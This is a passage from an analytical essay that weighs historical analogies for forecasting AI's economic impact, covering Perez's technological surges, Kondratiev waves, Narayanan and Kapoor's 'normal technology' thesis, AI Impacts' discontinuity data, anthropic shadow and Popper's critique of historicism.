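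### Carlota Perez's five surges

The economist Carlota Perez proposed in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that technological revolutions follow a repeating sequence. According to Technology Magazine's *What is Carlota Perez's deployment framework?* (2026), each revolution takes 50–60 years and has two periods with a crash between them. In the installation period, investors pay for new infrastructure and speculate until they create a bubble. After the crash, governments regulate finance and steer money towards practical uses. In the deployment period, the technology spreads widely and brings broad growth, until its markets fill up and the next revolution begins.

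Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question* lists the five surges. The table adds the event that Perez chose as each surge's starting point and the surge's best-known financial crisis.

| Surge | Starting event | Crash | Years from start to crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canals and textiles | Arkwright's cotton mill, 1771 | 1793 | 22 |
| Railways and steam | Stephenson's *Rocket*, 1829 | 1847 | 18 |
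| Steel and electricity | Carnegie's steelworks, 1875 | 1893 | 18 |
| Oil and mass production | Ford's Model T, 1908 | 1929 | 21 |
| Information and communications technology (ICT) | Intel's microprocessor, 1971 | 2000 | 29 |

Successive surges began 33 to 63 years apart, so the sequence is only loosely regular. Perez also chose the starting events when she already knew the dates of the crashes. If she had started the third surge with Edison's New York power station in 1882, its crash would have come 11 years after the start instead of 18.

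Her book came out two years after the crash of 2000, so the years since then are the closest thing to an out-of-sample test. The analyst at Creative Strategies read it at the time and concluded that a much larger build-out would follow the dot-com bubble. That prediction was right about the internet. But a second crash came in 2008, and productivity growth in rich countries slowed instead of rising. *Technological Revolution Cycles*, a summary of the theory, explains this by calling the ICT surge's turning point incomplete, but the theory is hard to refute if a turning point can last 25 years.

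### Is the AI boom a Perez bubble?

An August 2025 interview with Carlota Perez by the journalist John Thornhill was headlined "Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI". According to her website, financial dysfunction, populism, corporate power and climate change have brought us to a turning point. That would fit a late stage of the ICT surge. Burnett writes in *Understanding Technological Revolutions* that a sixth surge is arguably under way.

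The forecast depends heavily on this choice. If AI belongs to the ICT surge, at least one of the crashes is already over. If a sixth surge began with the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012, the earlier delays of 18 to 29 years put its crash between 2030 and 2041. If it began with ChatGPT in 2022, the same delays put the crash between 2040 and 2051.

Advance's *The AI bubble with four clocks out of sync* gives a reason to expect a crash that doesn't depend on these dates. Suppose the technology matures in 2032 and businesses adopt it widely by 2038, but investors need their returns by 2028. Share prices could then collapse even though the optimists were right about the technology. A crash could also do more lasting damage. *In the press*, a page on Carlota Perez's website, quotes the commentator Lü Peng, who warned in a May 2026 article about robots that if a technology never becomes useful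 enough, the end of the bubble is an endpoint rather than a turning point. The equipment left behind would also stop being useful sooner. Railway track from the 1840s was useful for decades, but AI chips become obsolete within several years.

AI would contradict Perez's sequence if it spread through the whole economy and brought broad productivity gains without a crash first. It would also contradict the sequence if decades passed after a crash without wide use, unless her supporters could say afterwards that the technology had never been good enough. For a fair test, they would need to specify in advance when the surge began, how large a fall counts as a crash, and when AI must be in wide use.

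A crash alone would be weak evidence for the theory. The US stock market has fallen by more than 40% about five times in the past hundred years. At that rate, there is roughly a 40% chance of another such fall in any decade, whatever happens to AI.

The sequence also has no stage that corresponds to a singularity. *Technological Revolution Cycles* reports Perez's view that the crash is followed by either a golden age or stagnation, depending on how institutions respond. Even the golden age ends when markets become saturated.

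### Do long waves exist?

Perez's theory belongs to a tradition that goes back to the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev, who in the 1920s described waves of about 50 years in prices and other economic data. Economists still dispute whether the waves are real.

The main statistical tool is spectral analysis, which splits a time series into regular cycles of different lengths and measures how much each contributes. *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics* (Korotayev and Tsirel, 2010) applied it to the growth of world output from 1870 to 2007 and found a cycle of 52–53 years. Data without such a cycle would produce one this strong between 4% and 5% of the time, so the result narrowly meets the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

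The 137 years of data contain about 2.6 waves. They also cover two world wars, the Great Depression and the long recovery after 1945, which could produce one large swing without any underlying cycle. *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves* reports the objection that there are too few observations for a rigorous spectral test, and uses wavelets, which allow a cycle's strength to change over time. Wavelets suit irregular data better, but they don't solve the problem of having so few waves to study.

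Inspecting data by eye is a poor test of whether long waves exist. In 1927 Eugen Slutsky, who worked at Kondratiev's institute in Moscow, showed that adding up random numbers produces convincing waves. Ozouni, Katrakylidis and Zarotiadis (2015), in *Investigating the Long Cycles of Capitalism with Spectral and Cross-Spectral Analysis*, think long waves are obvious even from a simple look at the data, though they acknowledge the doubts about them.

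Even if Kondratiev was right, his waves would not support Perez's sequence, because their dates don't match. *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics* dates one downswing from about 1970 to the late 1980s, an upswing from then until 2007–2008, and another downswing after that. Perez's fifth installation period, from 1971 to 2000, is therefore roughly half downswing and half upswing. The last two completed downswings lasted about 23 and 17 years. If the present one lasts about as long, it will end between about 2024 and 2031, so faster growth in those years would be equally consistent with a long wave and an AI boom.

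### "AI as Normal Technology"

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also expect AI to spread gradually, but they don't rely on a cycle. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously. Their median outcome, to which they attach no probabilities, is that AI's effects take decades and people and organisations stay in control.

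*AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of a technology into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides for the paper illustrate the first three stages with large language models, AI code editors and people making their own simple apps. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. Organisations can be slow to adapt even when the delay causes obvious problems. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century.

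*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns against confusing access to AI with use of it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

The first of these figures also suggests a weakness in the comparison with electricity. Use of the reasoning models rose sharply when GPT-5 began to choose between models automatically. A software company can change in a day what hundreds of millions of people use, which no electricity company could do. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that using a tool is still far from reorganising work around it.

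Narayanan and Kapoor more boldly predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the rival scenario *AI 2027*, replied that evolution on the African savannah didn't select people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of tools, not their biology, and that trained teams with fairly simple software can extract almost all the useful information from the available data. A forecasting contest could settle the dispute about forecasting better than either argument, provided the organisers decide beforehand which tools the human team may use.

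Their wider thesis is harder to test. They expect the world in 2027 to look much as it did in 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They also say new breakthroughs in capability should not count against them, because they predict slow effects, not slow research. Only a rapid change in the economy or society would clearly prove them wrong.

A year later, the journalist Thompson (2026) took up the thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. In a newsletter reply, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report that he accepts their economic argument because GDP growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment has risen even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. These facts fit both the thesis and most faster forecasts, few of which predicted an economic explosion by early 2026. If such an ordinary year had a 95% chance under the slow view and an 80% chance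 under a fast one, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2 in favor of the slow view.

Thompson disagrees about danger. He thinks AI is abnormal because new risks emerge that even its developers don't foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adapt, so their case against catastrophe depends on society building up its defences, not on slow adoption. The comparison with electricity therefore supports their economic forecast much more than their safety forecast.

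### Self-improvement and the industrial revolution

*AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual early effects wouldn't show that AI belongs with past technologies. The objection is sound, because how fast a technology arrives doesn't determine what it eventually does. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* adds that Narayanan himself seems to foresee AI systems to which company heads could hand over most big decisions, which was never possible with the dynamo.

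The main disagreement is over recursive self-improvement, the feedback behind Good's intelligence explosion. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that better design can't remove obstacles outside the machine, such as regulation, so their thesis would hold even with self-improvement. In a footnote they admitted that they are more likely to be wrong if it is achieved. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan made the exception part of his main claim, that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one through recursive self-improvement. This makes the forecast less likely to be wrong but also less useful here, because it no longer covers the event that a singularity forecast is about. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay on two case studies, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", which bears on whether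 such a discontinuity has begun but not on whether one will come.

Those who think AI will matter more than electricity did usually point out that AI could develop its own successor. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, writes that developers might soon build a system smart enough to do this, which would utterly transform the economy. Although Clark co-founded Anthropic and so has an interest in AI being important, the distinction doesn't depend on who makes it. Electric motors helped to build better motors, but engineers still had to design them.

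In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, Crawford describes growth as a process that improves its own mechanisms. Some improvements are small, like a new machine tool, some are large, like electric power, and a few are so fundamental that they reorganise civilisation. If AI is one of these few, it is comparable to farming or industry, as in Hanson's growth modes. *AI 2027* predicts that AI's impact over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

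AI could be as important as the Industrial Revolution without transforming the economy at the same speed. In Roodman's data, industrialisation took several generations to raise the growth rate of world output about fourfold. Forecasters who expect the same transformation in a decade have to add an assumption from outside the historical case, and most of them add self-improving AI.

History also gives reason for caution about such claims. The IMF (2025) points out that railways, steam-powered machinery and computers all raised hopes and fears as far-reaching as those about AI, yet two centuries of new technology have not led to ever-rising unemployment. But people could always move to work that machines couldn't do, so the record can't show what happens if little such work is left.

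### How often has technology jumped?

If the slow forecast holds only without a discontinuity, it would help to know how often discontinuities occur. The research group AI Impacts tried to find out in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so it came 95 years early.

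The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. They found a jump equal to at least ten years of progress in 20 trends and at least a hundred years in 15. In 12 trends (32%), a jump of at least a hundred years also clearly broke with the earlier pattern, and ten events caused all of these breaks. Nuclear weapons, for example, represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. Chess programs showed no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018.

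The 32% probably overstates the chance that an ordinary technology will jump, because the researchers went looking for abrupt changes. They used their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from others, then chose measures for which they could find data. AI Impacts (2019) says that it followed no formal procedure and that the sample is probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* made a rougher count of 50 technologies and found 12 with a big discontinuity. Perhaps four of those 12, or 8% of the 50, would meet AI Impacts' standard.

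Even with a perfect sample, the base rate would depend on the length of the period. The 32% covers the part of each trend that the researchers examined, which ranged from a few years to many centuries. AI Impacts also reports about 0.001 large, clear jumps per trend per year, which implies about a 2.5% chance of such a jump in a given trend over 25 years.

How big a jump a technology seems to make also depends on what kind of growth came before it. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically.

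A technology can improve suddenly without its effects changing suddenly. AI Impacts found that penicillin did not cause a drop in US syphilis deaths equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and impact, although we can't tell from one disease how widely the distinction applies.

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts examined whether a discontinuity, or sudden jump in progress, is especially likely with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. It put the default chance of a particular discontinuity quite low and found the arguments for a higher chance with AGI uncompelling, "but not decisively so". Past technologies could supply the starting figure, but any adjustment had to come from arguments about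 AI.

### Disputes about how to read history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are mostly about the history of technology, not the technology itself. They call the two sides "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Some transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, consider the change inevitable, while Bostrom considers it likely. Some skeptics, such as Modis, make long-range forecasts with a different curve. Others, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, distrust any forecast more than about ten years ahead.

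Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions: whether something non-biological can be intelligent, how much of history a forecaster should use, and whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, progresses steadily if the two keep pace, and reaches a singularity if innovations grow faster.

Their best historical example is the American writer Henry Adams. In the 1900s he extended the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration" for technology and then for thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His prediction had a definite date and was based on a real trend, but it was wrong for much the same reason as von Foerster's.

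They also find historical assumptions in evidence that seems independent of them. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who conducted the surveys, and people who answer questions about AGI probably already take it seriously. The results may therefore reflect the influence of the singularity argument and not be an independent test of it.

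Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that the answers to their three questions can't be proven scientifically. Researchers can measure whether innovations are outpacing bottlenecks, at least in particular fields. Fisher and Severini themselves cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. That estimate doesn't settle whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks, since large numbers of artificial researchers might more than make up for the decline.

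They also place a heavy burden of proof on transformationalists, who must show that the historical process has stayed much the same and that progress will remain exponential. That demand is fair to make of Kurzweil, but it doesn't apply to Clark, who argues that the process will change once machines do the research. The sceptics must also assume that past obstacles to progress will continue to impede it.

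### One factory, two forecasts

The same facts about the electrification of factories can support different conclusions. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a central shaft, and belts carried the power to each machine. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* describes how owners at first kept this system and changed only its power source. Many of them did not adopt "unit drive", with a separate motor for each machine, until the 1920s. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* explains that they could then abandon the central shaft and change the layout of the whole factory. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, so electricity took about 40 years to reach half of its potential use in factories.

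A slow forecast of AI is based on the time the redesign took. Managers had to learn a new way of organising work, and people may learn no faster today. On this forecast, half of workplaces will have reorganised around AI by 2062, forty years after the release of ChatGPT.

A fast forecast can be based on how soon old equipment is replaced. The economic historian Paul David attributed much of the delay to the cost of replacing steam-era factories that still worked. Suppose those factories lasted 40 years and office software lasts ten. If the delay shrinks in proportion, the date becomes 2032. It could be earlier still, because an AI system may be able to help redesign an office, which a motor couldn't do for a factory.

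Both forecasts are consistent with every fact about electrification, so more research into the 1920s won't fully decide between them, but comparing new and established companies today might. New companies have no old systems to replace, but they still have to learn how to organise their work. If they reorganise around AI much faster than established companies, old systems are probably the main obstacle. If both are equally slow, the main obstacle is probably learning.

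### What an analogy is good for

The best defence of historical analogies is that they can suggest a mechanism and where to look for it, even when there are too few cases to give a probability. AI Impacts set out partly to find which conditions precede jumps in technological progress, and some of its cases suggest that a new principle can change the speed of later progress as well as the current record. In 1987, a new superconducting material set a temperature record 140 years ahead of the trend, and the maximum superconducting temperature then began to rise about 14 times as fast as before. For AI, the equivalent check would be whether progress stays faster after a breakthrough or returns to its earlier pace.

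An analogy can also give reason to doubt a reassuring figure. Roots of Progress quotes a report on the 1860 US census that noted an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses" and that railways tended to increase their number and value. Trains took over long journeys, but people and goods still needed horses to reach the station. The number of American horses kept rising until about the First World War, then collapsed as cars, lorries and tractors took over the remaining work. Rising employment in jobs exposed to AI, which Thompson counts in favour of the slow forecast, could likewise mean that AI does only part of each job so far. The share of each job that still needs a person would be a better guide to future employment.

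## What the cases share and where they differ

Electricity, railways and computers are too few cases to give a probability for AI, and most of the other forecasts rest on even fewer. The table compares the forecasts, and its third column counts separate occurrences of whatever repeats or accelerates, not measurements. For example, von Foerster's 24 population estimates all describe the same world, so they count as one occurrence.

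| Forecast | What repeats or accelerates | Independent events | What it predicts | Probability given? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1900s | Coal extraction, then thought | One trend | Date: 2025 at the latest | No | Failed |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | World population | One world history | Date: 13 November 2026 | No, only a margin of 5.5 years | Close for 30 years, then failed |
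| Hanson, 2000 | Jumps to faster growth | Two, or three with animal brains | Speed: doubling in about two weeks, starting within a century | No | No new mode, and slower growth than his model gives |
| Roodman, 2020 | World output | One world history | Date: median 2047 | Yes | Growth far below the median path |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Milestones | One sequence | Date: about 2045 | No | Not yet due |
| Schmidhuber | Milestones | One sequence | Date: 2040 | No | Not yet due |
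| Modis and Korotayev | Milestones | One sequence | Direction: change slows down | No | Unclear |
| Morris, 2010 | Social development | Two declines and one escape | Date and outcome: "Singularity" or "Nightfall" by about 2103 | No | Not yet due |
| Turchin, 2010 | Long and short cycles of unrest | Three peaks of the short cycle, about one long cycle | Direction: more unrest by 2020 | No, only "likely" | Unrest rose |
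| Lifespans of states | Ends of states | 41 to more than 440 | Chance of ending | Yes | No test on a global society |
| Perez, 2002 | Technological surges | Five | Order: a crash, then a golden age or stagnation | No | Internet build-out, but a second crash and slow productivity growth |
| Kondratiev waves | Swings in economic growth | About 2.6 waves | Direction: an upswing from some point in 2024–2031 | No | Too early to judge |
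| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Slow spread of technologies | A few technologies | Speed: effects take decades | No | Ordinary growth, which rival forecasts also allow |
| AI Impacts | Jumps in technical progress | Ten events in 38 trends | How often jumps occur | Yes | Not a dated forecast |

### Dates and speeds, but few outcomes

Most of these authors predicted when something would happen or how fast. Morris tried to derive humanity's fate from his data but left two opposite outcomes open. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, but his chart shows only that the gaps between milestones shrink. The lifespan studies predict an ending, though it may be only a change of dynasty.

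Only Turchin's forecast and the long-wave forecasts of Perez and Kondratiev's followers depend on a sequence repeating. They are also among the most modest, predicting riots, a financial crash or a few decades of faster growth. The forecasts of a singularity all rely on trends rather than historical cycles.

Hanson's pattern is part cycle and part trend, and he forecast only one more jump. If the jumps continued, they would lead to a finite-time singularity. An economy that doubles every two weeks would complete eight doublings, about as many as the farming era had in his model, in 16 weeks. A mode 150 times faster would then double about every two hours and end within a day. Hanson's steps and Roodman's smooth curve therefore differ more in their path than in where they would lead if the pattern never broke.

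### How little two or three events can show

Suppose great economic transitions happen at random, at a constant average rate, and history contains three of them. The 95% interval for the expected number over the same period runs from 0.62 to 8.8, a factor of about 14. If the average were at the lower end, three or more transitions would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. With only two transitions, the interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2, a factor of about 30.

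Such wide intervals permit very different forecasts. If the record contains three transitions, the chance of another in a future period a tenth as long could be anywhere from 6% to 58%. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes a constant rate and agreement on what counts as a transition.

The studies of states have far more cases. The interval narrows to a factor of about 1.9 with Arbesman's 41 empires, and to about 1.4 with Ciliberti's 168. But these cases are the ends of regional powers, while the events that most resemble a singularity are the starts of farming and industry, and researchers can't collect more of those.

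### Several forecasts from the same estimates

Agreement between the forecasts would make up for some of this if they were independent, but several of them share data. Hanson and Roodman both relied on McEvedy and Jones's atlas for early population, so an error in the atlas affects both of their histories. Kurzweil, Modis and Korotayev drew on largely the same milestones.

Suppose a reader gives accelerating growth a 10% chance, then reads three forecasts, each based on evidence that is twice as probable if growth accelerates as if it doesn't. If the three are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 8, and the reader's estimate should rise to 47%. If all three restate one set of estimates, the ratio stays at 2, and the reader's estimate should rise only to 18%. Fitting a second equation to McEvedy and Jones's figures can show which equation describes them better, but it doesn't make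 the figures more accurate.

The radiocarbon studies that Garfinkel consulted are noisy, but they are more useful than another curve fitted to population estimates, because archaeologists' errors in dating finds have little to do with the guesses in a population atlas.

### Choices made after seeing the data

How well a curve fits can also depend on where the forecaster starts and stops the data. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) covers the years 1 to 1973. Over that period a simple hyperbola, the type of curve von Foerster used, accounts for 99.91% of the variation in world population. World output fits a quadratic hyperbola better, in which the number of years left until the curve becomes infinite is squared. This may be because output per person above subsistence itself rose with population. But the data stop long before world population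 fell below von Foerster's curve.

The near-perfect percentages don't show which curve is right either, because each curve also closely fits the data the other was matched to. The simple hyperbola accounts for 99.56% of the variation in output, and the quadratic one for 99.63% of the variation in population.

The date is even less secure. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an adjustable version of the 1960 equation, suggests moving doomsday to about 2100 and raising the exponent *k* from 0.99 to 1.17, which gives a looser but still reasonable fit by eye. If both curves pass through the same population in 1958, they never differ by more than about 40% in the preceding two thousand years, yet their doomsdays are 73 years apart.

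The choice of unit can matter more than any of this. Hanson's data cover two million years, with two transitions if we count the start of farming and the start of industry. If we measure time in years, the chance of another transition in the next century is about 0.01%. If we measure it in doublings of output, the chance is about one in three, because output has doubled only about 24 times in those two million years and would double about five more times in a century at today's pace. Hanson uses doublings, which seems sensible if growth itself brings on the next transition. If something else does, such as a rare lucky event, years may be the better unit. Because the one-in-three estimate rests on only two transitions, its 95% interval runs from about 5% to 77%.

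Such choices can produce a false pattern even if nobody cheats. Three possible start dates, two units and two lists of events make twelve versions of an analysis. If each version independently had a 5% chance of looking impressive by accident, there would be a 46% chance that at least one did. Real versions overlap, so the true chance is lower, but it is well above the 5% that someone reading only the published version would assume.

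### Popper's case against predicting history

More data and stricter habits would help with those problems, but not if the causes of growth or unrest change, which the philosopher Karl Popper thought was bound to happen. He argued against historicism, the belief that history develops by fixed laws towards a definite end, and used Marx as his main example.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper explained why astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead but historians can't predict revolutions. He argued that science mostly makes conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". To predict Y unconditionally, a scientist must also know that X will happen. This works for eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats the same motions, but human society is neither isolated nor repetitive.

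Popper also separated laws from trends. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, while a trend describes one stretch of history and can reverse when the conditions behind it change. Population growth is a clear example of a trend. In *Models of the World human population growth* (2009), the growth rate rises in step with population until there are about three billion people, then peaks at 2.1% a year and falls. Up to 1960 the rise looked like a law, but it depended on how many children families chose to have.

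Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes Karl Popper's remark that no amount of watching a single caterpillar would help anyone predict the butterfly. Biologists can predict it because they have seen other caterpillars change. Turchin has many societies to compare, and the studies of lifespans have hundreds, but von Foerster, Roodman and Kurzweil each had only one case, the history of the world.

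Popper later claimed to have gone further and refuted historicism on logical grounds. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from his 1957 preface. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will know in future, since anyone who could would know it already, so nobody can predict the course of history. He conceded that this rules out only predictions of developments that new knowledge would affect. The argument might therefore not rule out a forecast of riots in the next decade, but it applies very directly to a forecast about machines that make discoveries.

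The argument is weaker against some forecasts than Popper thought. We can estimate roughly how much people will discover without knowing what they will discover. A publisher, for example, can estimate how many physics papers will appear next year without knowing their findings. The argument therefore counts more against predictions of outcomes, which depend on what the new machines turn out to be like, than against predictions of speed. It also rules out only confident predictions, because someone who gives a 30% chance of much faster growth this century does not claim to know what will be discovered.

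Perone makes a similar complaint about Kurzweil in a 2017 essay, *The same old historicism, now on AI*. He objects to treating "exponential laws" as science when they are observed trends, not to imagining the future or even to Kurzweil's particular predictions. The objection seems fair, because Kurzweil doesn't state any conditions under which his straight line through the milestones would bend.

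### Extinction leaves no historians

The past events behind these forecasts can't include a human extinction, however dangerous earlier upheavals were, because nobody would be left to record it.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that kill observers. Their example can be restated with 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption over some long period. Life survives an eruption only 10% of the time. Afterwards, 500 planets have had no eruption, 450 are dead, and 50 have had an eruption and survived. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, only one in eleven has an eruption in its record, although the true chance was one in two, 5.5 times higher.

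The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. The geologists have two pieces of evidence, the eruptions they find and the survival of life. Life would be very unlikely to survive for long if eruptions were frequent.

Suppose geologists find one eruption in eleven periods and compare two hypotheses, a true rate of one in two and a true rate of one in eleven. Survival through all eleven periods is about 281 times as probable at the lower rate. Given survival, finding exactly one eruption is about 4 times as probable at the higher rate, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1. The geologists would get the same ratio if they treated eruptions as tosses of a biased coin and ignored the possibility that they might not have survived.

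Thomas tests the idea by imagining a Martian who watches the earth from safety and would have survived its destruction. She and a geologist on earth know the same facts about past eruptions, so it would be odd if they had to draw different conclusions. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online post, also concludes that the naive estimate is probably fine, though its author worries about missing something because so many clever people accept the original argument. Thomas's case seems stronger than that argument, since evidence isn't worthless just because people could not have found different evidence.

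Thomas's answer is less reassuring about a singularity, though, than it might seem. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years. Thomas explains that this record supports a natural extinction risk of one in 100 million a year about a million times more strongly than a risk of seven in 100,000 a year. That is good evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, which were present throughout. But nobody has lived through a year with machines that far surpass people, so there is no survival record to count, with or without a correction.

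### How far weak evidence should move a forecast

Despite these problems, the historical record still provides weak evidence. Growth rates have changed enormously at least twice, and complex societies have failed many times. Those facts don't depend on which curve someone fits to the data, and they count against being nearly certain that the present pattern will last.

On the "settled" view, the great changes in growth are over, and the chance of another in the next hundred years is 1%. On the "recurring" view, they continue at the past rate of about one in twelve doublings of output, which gives a 34% chance. A forecaster who gives the recurring view a 10% chance of being right, and the settled view the other 90%, should put the overall chance of a great change at 4.3%.

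The historical record contains evidence both for and against recurrence. Suppose that two past jumps are three times as probable if such jumps recur as if they don't. That figure is a judgement, because two events are too few to settle it. Output has doubled about three times since 1960 without a new jump, but this counts only slightly against recurrence. Even if jumps do recur, the chance of seeing none in three doublings is 78%. The combined likelihood ratio in favour of recurrence is 3 × 0.78, or about 2.3.

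| Initial chance that the recurring view is right | Chance of a great change, before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 18% | 24% |

The forecast in the middle row nearly doubles, which would matter to anyone planning for the century, but a great change is still unlikely. If the two jumps were ten times as probable under the recurring view, instead of three times, the 7.8% would become 16%. The forecaster's starting estimate affects the result more than the historical evidence does, and that estimate has to come from another source, such as evidence about what AI systems can do.

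A person with the confidence in the top row needs a reason for it, even if it seems to let them ignore history. Someone who began undecided and looked only at the steady growth since 1960 would give the settled view 56%. To reach 99%, they would need a reason to think another jump can't happen, such as a firm limit on energy or on the supply of new ideas. Sixty years of steady growth is not such a reason, because in Hanson's model a farmer could have pointed to several thousand years of steady growth before the next jump.

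Sixty years of steady growth is strong evidence against Roodman's curve, which requires the growth rate to keep rising, but hardly any evidence against rare jumps. It can therefore justify dropping a date such as 2047, but not much confidence that nothing will change.

The record of states supports a similar but narrower point. On Arbesman's figures, a state has about a 20% chance of ending within fifty years, so anyone who is 99% sure that a particular government will last that long needs special reasons. The 20% figure does not apply to the whole world. The 7.8% figure does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, since farming and industry both raised growth but only industry eventually made many people rich.

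## What would count as a test

A careful forecaster should adjust their forecast only slightly based on the historical record, so stronger evidence has to come from predictions that could turn out wrong. Researchers can hide recent data from a model and see whether it predicts them, register forecasts before the events, or look for a measurement for which rival models predict different values in the near future. These methods all work better for testing predictions of dates and speeds than predictions of outcomes.

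### Hiding the later data

Hanson and Roodman both tested their models on hidden data, which avoids a long wait for results. But both already knew that data when they chose their equations, which can make a test too easy. For example, an economist today knows that population growth peaked in the 1960s. If asked to predict the population in 2000 from data up to 1960, they will probably choose an equation that can level off, although little in the earlier data favoured one. That equation may then pass a test that von Foerster's failed, but only because the economist knew something von Foerster couldn't have known.

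A language model trained only on text from before a cut-off date might help, because its training data would not include what happened next. It could also supply missing baselines, such as how likely a rise in American unrest seemed before Turchin's forecast.

Such a model would reduce hindsight without removing it. A web page dated 2009 may contain a paragraph added in 2015, and a scan of a Victorian book may include a modern introduction. The people who train the model to answer questions may use present-day examples. Researchers could check for later information by asking the model about events that no contemporary could have foreseen, such as the date of a large earthquake, and seeing whether it does better than chance. But they would still choose the questions with hindsight, since unrest in the 2010s is an obvious topic only because it happened.

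Earlier cut-off dates also leave less text to learn from. If a model trained on text up to 1800 failed to predict industrial growth, the cause might be a weak model rather than an unpredictable event. Researchers can run the model many times, but every run tests it on the same history.

### Scoring forecasts made in advance

Hindsight can't influence a forecast registered before the event, but testing the forecast requires a long wait. The forecasting site Metaculus has collected such forecasts for measures of technology, development and social progress over the next century. According to *Forecasting Our World in Data*, the forecasts came from 20 selected professionals and a public tournament.

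To compare such forecasts fairly, the organisers need a proper scoring rule, one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rising unrest scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if unrest rises, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

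Under this rule, where lower scores are better, overstating or understating your confidence worsens your expected score. Someone who believes the chance is 70%, and says so, expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming certainty would raise the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25.

A score means little without a baseline. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of rising unrest in each of ten countries, and unrest rises in seven of them. Its average score is 0.22, which is better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. But a person who ignored wages, elites and debt and said 70% for every country would have scored 0.21, so the model has shown no skill. The 70% would have to come from data on earlier decades, or the baseline would benefit from hindsight too.

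### The record of long-range forecasters

The best direct evidence on forecasts over decades comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged which borders would change.

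The specialists did well on nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, about 12% of the cases on the list ended in a declared nuclear power. Always predicting no change would have scored about 0.12, where lower is better, and knowing the 12% figure in advance and giving it for every country would have scored about 0.105. The specialists scored about 0.05, although they spent only about a minute on each country. On borders, they did no better than well-educated generalists, though both groups beat the baseline.

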